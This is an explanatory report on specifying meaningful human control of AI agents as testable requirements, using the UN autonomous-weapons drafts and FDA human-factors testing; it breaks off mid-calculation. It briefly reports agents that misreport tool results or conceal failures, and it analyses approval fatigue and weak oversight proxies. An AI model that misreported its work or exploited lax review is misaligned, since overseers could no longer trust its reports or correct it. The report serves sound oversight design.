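# Meaningful human control as checkable requirements for AI agents

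## What human control means and what makes a requirement checkable

Meaningful human control is the demand that human involvement in a system's consequential decisions be informed, timely and effective. It began as a demand that people, not autonomous weapons, control the use of force. Writers on the courts, driverless cars and medical software later took it up. It now appears in work on AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps.

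The opposite of meaningful human control is nominal control, a human step that exists on paper but could not in practice change the outcome. The two can look identical from outside. Both have an overseer, the person who is supposed to watch the agent and be able to stop, correct or overrule it, and both may have a stop button and a long log of approvals. Anyone who has to specify meaningful control, or judge whether a product provides it, therefore needs testable requirements.

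### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2013 Article 36, a British NGO that works on the law and policy of weapons, published *Killer Robots*, a commentary comparing two official statements of the UK government's position. A defence minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had held that this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

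The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little. The NGO Article 36 pointed out that someone will always set certain parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. It therefore called for *meaningful* human control *over individual attacks*, with three minimum requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

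A second paper that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), gave the standard example of nominal control, in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else.

States picked the phrase up quickly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining it and reports that many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion at a UN expert meeting in May 2014. But people were already leaving out what the control was meant to cover, so some spoke of control over weapon systems and others of control over their "critical functions". UNIDIR called "meaningful" inherently subjective, but doubted that this made the term unusable, since the law of armed conflict also leaves terms such as "unnecessary suffering" undefined. That defence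 is reasonable for a treaty, whose parties can argue out the meaning over decades, but it doesn't help an engineer who must pass or fail an agent before release. Article 36 (2016) itself described the phrase as an approach for structuring debate.

The most influential account outside the military comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions in 2018. *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates them for designers. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or works with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) examine the idea in driving, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance and find no universally accepted definition. They credit the concept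 to the two philosophers in one place and the term to Article 36, an NGO that used it five years before the philosophers' proposal, in another.

### Why AI agents are hard to oversee

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it run code, call other programs or message other agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts what happened when Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. No single step caused the failure, and an overseer who reviewed the discounts one at a time might well have approved each of them.

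Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. The overseer also can't rely on the record alone, because agents sometimes call a tool with the wrong inputs, misreport what the tool returned, or deliver a report that conceals a failure.

Agents' tools increasingly act on the world as well as read from it. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of 177,436 published agent tools, found that tools for taking action rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. Downloads are not the same as use, but the number of published servers that let an agent execute payments also rose, from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

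One person may also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of its in-house users regularly started over 60 hours of agent work a day. To check all of that work in an eight-hour shift, a person would have to review more than seven and a half hours of agent activity every hour.

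Better interfaces can reduce some of the load of supervision. In a controlled study with 16 participants, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that an interface for supervising parallel coding agents helped people finish more tickets with less tracking effort. Some participants also felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them, which is a problem if they are supposed to catch errors.

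### Approving, supervising and setting bounds

A human "in the loop" approves each action before the agent carries it out. A human "on the loop" watches the agent run and can stop it. A person can also set limits beforehand, such as on spending or running time, and leave the agent alone within them.

Approval looks the safest because nothing happens without a person's consent, but reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner reviews every reply, she again spends all day making individual decisions. People who receive many such requests also stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves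 a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one later command, and if the agent asks only after an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

Supervision fits the way experienced users work. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. But supervision requires someone who is paying attention and a stop that takes effect before the harm occurs. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish write that supervision breaks down when communications are lost, when responses are needed faster than people can give them, when there are too many systems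 to watch, or when there is too much information to absorb. In those cases, they write, control in advance may be the only feasible kind.

Whether bounds set in advance count as control is disputed, since Article 36 began by denying that mission parameters were enough. Its treatment of existing weapons suggests that they sometimes do. A commander who fires a sensor-fused munition chooses the area it will search, and the weapon then strikes the first object that matches its programmed target. Article 36 accepted that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is at risk there. On this view, bounds amount to control when they are tight enough for the person who sets them to foresee what could happen within them.

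Baum and colleagues defend a more ambitious version for agents, in which the person in charge writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand control back to a human, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They present this as a complement to live intervention, because the conditions for handing back control determine when a person steps in.

Such a condition can be quite exact. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated classifier, not the user, checks each action of the company's coding agent. If the agent cannot make progress after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. This setting has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, so many users no longer approve every action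 by default.

### The four parts of a checkable requirement

A checkable requirement states a property, a measure, a threshold and a test precisely enough that two competent checkers would reach the same verdict. The property is what should be true of the agent or its oversight. The measure is the quantity a checker observes, with its unit and its start and end points. The threshold separates a pass from a fail. The test is the procedure, including who takes part, under what conditions and how many times.

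Specifications often contain sentences like "the operator can intervene in good time". The table compares that sentence with a version for an agent that pays supplier invoices. Both the agent and the figures are invented.

| Part | "The operator can intervene in good time" | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Some kind of timely intervention | The overseer can halt the agent before a wrong payment leaves the company's account |
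| Measure | None | Seconds from the alert on the overseer's screen to the agent's last action |
| Threshold | "Good time" | At most 60 seconds, in at least 95 of 100 trials |
| Test | None | 100 trials without warning, on ordinary shifts, while the overseer supervises four agents |

Two checkers could argue all afternoon about the middle column. With the right-hand column they need a stopwatch and a tally.

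The number of trials greatly affects how often a weak overseer passes a test. "95% of the time" could mean at least 95 successes out of 100, or at least 19 out of 20. Suppose an overseer's true success rate is 90%, below the standard, and the trials are independent. By the binomial formula, that overseer has about a 39% chance of passing the 20-trial test by luck, but about a 6% chance of passing the 100-trial test.

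The 60-second figure, however, has to come from the facts of the case, here how soon the bank releases the money, and from a decision about how much risk is acceptable, not from a procedure. Roff and Moyes (2016) write in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that "timely" may range from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting. They say that deciding where to draw the line for weapons is political and not purely technical. For a company's agent, it is at least a management decision that someone should sign.

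### Machine, person and organisation

To meet the 60-second limit in the example, the software has to obey the stop command, and the overseer has to notice the alert, understand it and act. The company also has to give the overseer the authority to halt payments without first asking a manager, and a workload that leaves time to look at alerts.

Roff and Moyes' elements of control divide in much the same way. Some concern the machine, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Others concern the user, who needs accurate information and the ability to act in time. The last is accountability, which only an organisation or a legal system can provide. Boardman and McNeish report six dimensions of control from NATO research, most of which describe the person: freedom to choose, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of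 the system, and ability to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree, so each needs a threshold before it can be a requirement.

The division determines which kinds of test are possible. An engineer can send a stop command ten thousand times overnight and get nearly the same result each time. People tire, learn and differ from one another, so the result of testing them holds only for a certain kind of overseer under certain conditions. To test the organisation, a checker mostly reads rosters, training records and delegations of authority, then finds out whether they match what staff do.

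It also shows who has to fix a failure. Mitchell and colleagues complain that users currently carry almost all the burden of oversight, while developers and deployers provide hardly any of the mechanisms users need. A specification that requires only a stop button leaves users in the same position.

### Measuring reliably and measuring the right thing

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, even when another checker does it. It is valid if it captures the property that people care about. The four parts of a checkable requirement mostly ensure reliability. Validity needs a separate argument, because many of the relevant properties cannot be measured directly and must be assessed through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property.

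One example from the weapons debate is the sensor-fused munition, which identifies an armoured vehicle by features such as the heat of its engine. The sensor may measure that heat very consistently, but Article 36 noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match the same signature.

Approval counts are the equivalent for agents. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anyone with access to the logs would get the same number, and it shows that a human step took place. It doesn't show whether the human would have caught a dangerous command, since most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session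 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The planted command is a much better measure of human control than the approval count, though it is still a proxy. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a product that replaces human approval. Developers with their own data at stake might look harder, but they would have to do far better than 13.6% to provide dependable control.

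Interruptions are a weaker proxy for human control than they seem. Experienced users interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But in its own data, the most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Much of this is ordinary steering, which is little evidence of whether the user would stop a harmful action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends scoring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, instead of whether an approval prompt is present.

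A requirement can also capture something central to human control without being checkable. The tracking condition, for example, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, but two competent people could watch the same agent for a week and disagree about whether it does.

Even the invoice requirement in the table has a validity problem, because it times the overseer's reaction from when the alert appears. If the alert comes ten minutes after the wrong payment, an overseer who reacts within 60 seconds passes every trial even though the money is already gone. Timing from the agent's first wrong action would fix this but make the test harder to run, because the checker would need to know exactly when the error happened. The surest way to know that is to plant the error deliberately.

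## What the weapons debate asks for, clause by clause

For more than ten years, states have met in Geneva to try to agree on what human control of a weapon consists of. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They are discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. From 2024 to 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group responsible for drafting and kept its working draft, known as the rolling text.

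The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, collects wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus. Its central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The text does not use the word "meaningful". Campaigners had noticed the trend, as shown by a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in the programme that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, published for the group's last session.

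Paragraph 7 of the third part, Box III, lists five measures states should take to ensure this control. It is the closest thing the weapons debate has to a specification, and most of its clauses have an obvious counterpart for an AI agent. But states only "should" take the measures, and "inter alia" makes the list open-ended, so a tester has no firm basis for failing a weapon that lacks one of them.

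### Chain of command (7A)

States should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human must assess the legal obligations, especially as they apply to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Someone must also give due regard to ethical considerations.

A tester can check much of this from documents. For a sample of twenty missions, the tester could look up who authorised each one, which order gave that person the authority, and when a human completed the legal assessment. During an exercise, the tester could telephone the responsible officers without warning to find out whether they know they are responsible.

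The quality of the assessment is harder to check. A commander who signs the same form before every mission would pass the document check even though their control is effectively nominal. One remedy is to include in the exercise a mission that a competent military lawyer would refuse, and see whether the assessor refuses it. The clause also doesn't say whether one assessment can cover a single attack, a whole mission or a deployment of several months, and "due regard" for ethics has no measure.

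### Targets, duration, area and number of engagements (7B)

The people responsible should be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.

This clause is the easiest of the five to check, because each limit is a list or a quantity with a unit. If the limits are two hours and three engagements, a tester can present a target after two hours and one minute, or a fourth target after three engagements, and see whether the weapon fires. Testers can check scope limits for AI agents the same way.

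However, the clause's measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates in the expert group's final week. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is an automatic transcript, not an official record.

Each limit also depends on the others. Suppose a commander confines a weapon to a small valley and checks that there are no civilian vehicles in it. A lorry 30 kilometres away, travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, can be in the valley half an hour later. The check is still useful if the weapon searches for targets for ten minutes, but if it searches for six hours, the commander can infer very little from the check about what the weapon will encounter, even though the area is the same size.

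A cap on engagements works differently, because it limits the damage when other safeguards fail. If a weapon misidentifies tractors as tanks, a cap of three means it can hit at most three tractors. Without a cap, only its ammunition, operating area and time limit restrict the number of mistakes.

"Adequately anticipated" is partly testable. Before each trial, the people responsible could write down what they expect the weapon to strike, and the tester could then count how often they were right. Someone would still have to decide what share of correct predictions is adequate.

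### Changes to the mission (7C)

Under this clause, the system should not be able to significantly modify its mission parameters, for example through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

A tester can save the target list, the boundaries, the time limit and the recognition software before a mission and compare them with the versions afterwards. Every difference should match a human authorisation in the log. The tester can also try to provoke a change, for example by placing many targets just outside the weapon's boundaries.

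The word "significantly" makes this clause hard to check. A weapon that changes its route to avoid a storm has in a sense altered its mission, but few people would mind. A weapon that lowers the confidence it needs before firing from 95% to 80% has in effect widened its definition of a target, even though its target list is unchanged. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting where In den Bosch presented a revised draft, he said that it now used "material" because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" doesn't set a numerical threshold either. A checkable version would name the parameters that the system may never change without a human and the ones that it may adjust itself.

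A later draft barred changes "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel objected to requiring a human for every modification and proposed barring only changes "in a way that would violate IHL", because lawful updates can happen within limits that people have fixed beforehand. That is a reasonable engineering point, but Israel's wording would make the clause much harder to check. A technician can look for a missing authorisation in a log, but deciding whether a change would violate IHL takes a lawyer, and the answer would probably be disputed.

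### Deactivation (7D)

People should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

A tester can measure how many seconds pass between the stop command and the point when the weapon can no longer strike, and can repeat the trial with the radio link jammed. "Timely" sets no time limit, and no single limit would suit every weapon, because the limit depends on how long the weapon takes between selecting a target and hitting it. If that takes 20 seconds and the stop command needs 30 seconds to work, the command will take effect too late to save a target the weapon has already selected.

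The clause also says "and/or", so a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy it as long as it destroys itself at some point. Self-destruction may well be the best outcome available when a weapon has lost contact with its operator, but it is a limit set in advance and doesn't let anyone intervene.

The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines already sets numerical limits for mechanisms of this kind. No more than 10% of remotely delivered mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. So states have agreed on failure rates by consensus before, though for a much simpler device.

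### Perimeter and military objects (7E)

States should limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

The perimeter overlaps the geographical limit in 7B and is about as easy to test. A tester can compare the weapon's recorded track with the boundary, including in trials with jammed satellite navigation. The user again decides the size of the perimeter.

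The restriction to military objects is hard to check when an object's military status can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only because of their current use, purpose or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but is carrying civilians again before the strike. A tester can read a target list and see whether everything on it is military by nature. If the list includes buses that soldiers are using, the tester would need to know who is on the bus when the weapon fires, and the weapon would need to detect this too. By July 2026 the draft no longer contained the restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in the stricter form, "military objectives by nature".

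### What older criteria add

None of the five measures requires anyone to watch the weapon while it operates. They also leave out the demand by the NGO Article 36 that a person take a positive action to start each attack, and they don't mention the informed user or the predictable, reliable and transparent technology on Roff and Moyes' list.

Other parts of the rolling text cover some of this by calling for understandable interfaces, training, realistic simulations, and steps to reduce automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The text says states should reduce it "as much as possible", which is too vague to test.

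In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which sorts control measures into three kinds: limits on the weapon's parameters of use, limits on its environment, and arrangements for how people interact with it. Under this scheme, the clauses on targets, duration, mission changes and deactivation mostly limit the weapon, and the perimeter clause limits the environment. Only the chain of command and the option to deactivate concern what people do, so paragraph 7 is much stronger on limits set in advance than on live supervision. SIPRI (2021) mapped the type and degree of human–machine interaction that IHL might require, to help states form their views and not as legal advice.

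US policy has the same combination of a vague standard and fairly exact limits. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and "appropriate" is no easier to measure than "meaningful". But according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

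That fallback, which paragraph 7 lacks, is worth copying. An engineer can see from it what the system must do when it reaches a limit, and a tester can check it by setting up a mission that the weapon cannot finish in time. The commander would have to write down the intended limits beforehand so that the tester had something to compare the result with.

### A minimum or a menu

Much of the argument in the group's final week was about whether the measures were obligatory. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC argued that all of them were required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It said the measures were already general and would become meaningless if states treated them as optional. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

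Israel took the opposite view. It regarded the listed measures as practical tools that might help in particular circumstances, and wanted the opening words to read "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not see the measures as cumulative obligations either. Norway praised the chair's compromise wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording may have been clever diplomacy, but nobody could use it as a test, because two competent checkers would have no way to agree whether a weapon without a deactivation mechanism had failed.

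States also argued about whether control must continue after launch. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when an operator is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Few in the exchange disagreed. The ICRC accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but read it as requiring people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

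The main disagreement was over a sentence in the chair's draft that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Israel thought this was too demanding because it might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan, which distinguished care (a standard of conduct) from capacity (an ability to act), thought it was too weak. It argued that a state could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards.

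Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity is the most useful one in the debate for writing requirements, because the two need different tests. A checker can judge care by looking at what the commander knew and did before launch, but testing capacity means launching the weapon, changing the situation and seeing whether the commander can still stop or redirect it. A careful commander whose weapon doesn't respond to commands would pass only the test of care.

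Norway replied to Singapore that human control need not be constant, but if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. Norway added that a determination before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess when circumstances change.

States also disagreed about the order of the words. Israel and the UK preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control". Israel feared that readers would take the older phrase as a demand for ongoing human control over the system. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could suggest that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that it is people who set the area, limit the duration and keep the ability to deactivate the system.

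The United States and Russia doubted that a new standard was needed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the US said "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, that IHL did not require it, and that states understood such terms differently. The US wanted the group to spell out existing IHL and specific measures for applying it. In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

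Russia called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. The US is right that the phrase has no settled meaning, but if every state chooses its own methods, there will be no common threshold either.

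### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the report with the rolling text of June 2026 and found that many of the safeguards were missing.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of autonomous engagements | Limit listed in December and June | Dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
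| Changes to mission parameters | Barred without a human in December and June | Dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21, though Türkiye cited a paragraph on the subject that day |
| Use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Prohibited in December and June | Prohibition dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent in December, present in June | Dropped, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
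| Manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Restricted in December and June | Dropped; the chair had removed the paragraph by 3 September |

It is unclear what happened to the clause on mission parameters. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye gave its understanding of the text agreed so far on the afternoon of 4 September. It said that "paragraph 36D" did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, including functions for self-protection and navigation. So a clause on the subject still existed a few hours before the report was adopted. Either delegates deleted it that evening, or it survived in a form that Hankyoreh 21 did not count as the same safeguard. Anyone citing the clause as agreed language should quote paragraph 36 of the adopted report, not a draft.

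The cap on engagements was removed even though the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria had all asked to keep or restore it. Norway conceded that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but thought that limiting how many could occur before some kind of reauthorisation was very practical guidance. Losing the cap matters considerably for testers, who can count engagements but not "scale".

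Hankyoreh 21 reports that Russia, India and Israel objected to terms such as traceability and explainability because their meaning was unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already in use in AI and robotics, and offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. A tester could easily check whether a weapon meets that definition by choosing past engagements at random and asking someone to reconstruct them from the records.

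Predictability was harder. Türkiye said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve it but still wanted systems to be predictable. They could have settled this with a rate, such as the share of trials in which the weapon does what its operators expected, but they would have had to agree on the number.

When he presented the adopted report, In den Bosch described a requirement that people "can" understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS. He had explained the day before the adoption that it was difficult to ensure understanding itself. This wording gives testers a weaker requirement. They could check whether operators understand a weapon by asking them what it will do, but a good manual might be enough to meet a requirement that operators can understand it.

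The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects was deleted after two different objections. Israel said that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The US considered the clause redundant because another clause already confined LAWS to lawful uses. Austria replied that the prohibition had been in the text for a long time without any delegation questioning it, and that it fully reflected existing law. If Austria was right about the law, deleting the clause changed no state's obligations, but it removed a property that people could have tested in trials, which a general duty to obey the law does not provide.

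The report defines its subject as any set of weapons and technical parts that work together and could find, choose and attack a target with no human at the controls. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that carry out these steps may change from one attack to the next. A tester might therefore not know in advance what to test. The same problem can arise with an AI agent that calls on other agents and outside tools.

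Opinions of the report differed. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still saw a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the text sufficient to start negotiating, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made. Türkiye joined the consensus but maintained that the work should not lead to a legally binding instrument.

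### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year.

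That majority was not enough under the consensus rule. An all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The Guardian attributed the outcome to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russian and US opposition. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the same decision as opening a path to an international agreement.

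The experts will work on the document until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend what legal force it should have, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Until then, anyone who borrows the Geneva measures for a specification will have to supply the numbers themselves.

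## How medical device rules turn human oversight into tests

Medical device regulators have had to be more exact than the diplomats in Geneva, because they must decide whether a particular pump or ventilator can go on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends a procedure for testing a manufacturer's claim that the clinician stays in charge. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the procedure step by step.

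FDA revised this guidance on 3 August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the new definitions draw on two international standards: ISO 14971, on risk management, and IEC 62366-1, on designing devices that people can use safely. Johner Institute lists the 2015 edition of IEC 62366-1 among the standards FDA recognises. The consultancy Emergo by UL found in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA's core expectations for testing had not changed. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another method that satisfies the law.

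### Finding the critical tasks

Suppose a company promises that a nurse can always stop its infusion pump from delivering a wrong dose. The company first describes the nurses, their training and the wards they work on. It then lists the steps the nurse must take: hear the alarm, find the right pump, read the display, decide that the dose is wrong and press stop. For each step, the company asks what the nurse might fail to notice, misunderstand or do wrong. Noise on the ward can drown out the alarm. If there are several pumps of the same model around one bed, the nurse may stop the wrong one.

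Two standard methods help make the list complete. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each user action and works forward to the possible harm. Fault tree analysis starts from the harm, such as a tenfold overdose, and works back to its possible causes. Both depend on what a team of experts can think of, and FDA warns that use errors often surprise them. The company therefore also watches nurses use prototypes and looks up complaints about similar pumps.

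Next, the manufacturer decides which tasks matter most. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For use errors, FDA relies mainly on severity because the probability is very difficult to determine. Its 2016 guidance defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all.

FDA's definition of a critical task is worth copying for AI agents. Under it, pressing stop is critical whenever failing to press it could cause serious harm, even if an overseer needs the button only once a year. A team that multiplied probability by severity could easily decide to leave such a rarely used button untested.

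### Designing the error out

The company then tries to remove the hazards it has found. ISO 14971 ranks the options, and FDA's guidance gives examples of each. The best option is a design that makes the error impossible, such as a connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube. Protective measures come next, including interlocks, warning screens and alerts. Written warnings and training come last, because the manual may not be at hand and people forget what they learned.

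By this ranking, much of what companies call human oversight is fairly weak. The strongest control is to give the agent no access to the customer database, so that it cannot delete it. A prompt for the overseer to confirm each deletion is a protective measure, which ranks second. A policy of checking deletions carefully ranks last, because it only gives the overseer information, as a user manual does.

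FDA also counts automating an error-prone manual task as safe design. This is reasonable when a tired nurse would otherwise calculate doses by hand, but the nurse then has to monitor the machine, and people make different mistakes when monitoring than when calculating.

### The validation test

When the design is final, the company tests it with people who represent its real users. The participants carry out every critical task in conditions close to real use, including dim light, competing alarms and interruptions if the ward has them. The company defines success for each task before the test starts.

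Many of the FDA's detailed recommendations are meant to keep companies from making the test too easy. Company employees should not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Participants should get the same training as real users, then take a break of at least an hour, and sometimes days, so that they have time to forget some of it. Nobody should coach them, and they should not think aloud, because real users don't normally narrate what they are doing. The test should include dangerous situations even if they are rare.

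The observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They time a task only if speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator, and the company defined the task as time-critical in advance. Some tasks consist of knowing something, such as that a device must never operate in an oxygen-rich room, and the company tests these with open, neutrally worded questions. Participants are also interviewed at the end, but FDA does not accept interviews in place of observation, because people may make errors without noticing them.

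If participants fail a critical task, the company has to find out why and show with data that its fix works. Telling FDA that it will add training, reword the manual or fix the problem in the next version is not enough. FDA accepts some remaining risk where further changes are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harm. In one of its hypothetical cases, several users of a blood glucose meter read the warning but skip the disinfectant wipe because "that's just not how I do it", a habit that redesigning the meter is unlikely to change.

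Not every new version of a device needs a new test. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July town hall, two FDA staff members explained a scheme that took effect on 1 August. If the users, interface, setting, training and labelling are all unchanged, the company sends a short justification. If something has changed but new test data seem unnecessary, it sends a detailed rationale. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that if the change affects critical tasks, this rationale should include objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. If new test data do seem necessary, the company submits a full report with a validation test. Replacing an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a touchscreen, for example, calls for a full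 report.

One of the examples is a poor model for AI agents. A company improves the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the interface, and FDA recommends only the short justification. But the new algorithm may miss different lesions from the old one, so doctors who had learned the old one's weaknesses may now look in the wrong places. An overseer would face the same problem after an update to the AI model behind an agent, even if the interface stayed the same. However, the scheme governs what a company submits, not which tests it should run, and FDA reviews the algorithm's accuracy separately.

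### What 15 participants can show

The 2016 guidance sets a general minimum of 15 participants for each distinct group of users. If nurses and patients both operate a device, the company needs at least 30 people. Even if all 15 participants in a group succeed, the result is far from statistical proof that the device works for that group.

Let *p* be the true share of users who would fail the task. If the participants are a random sample and don't influence one another, the chance that all 15 succeed is (1 − *p*)^15. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

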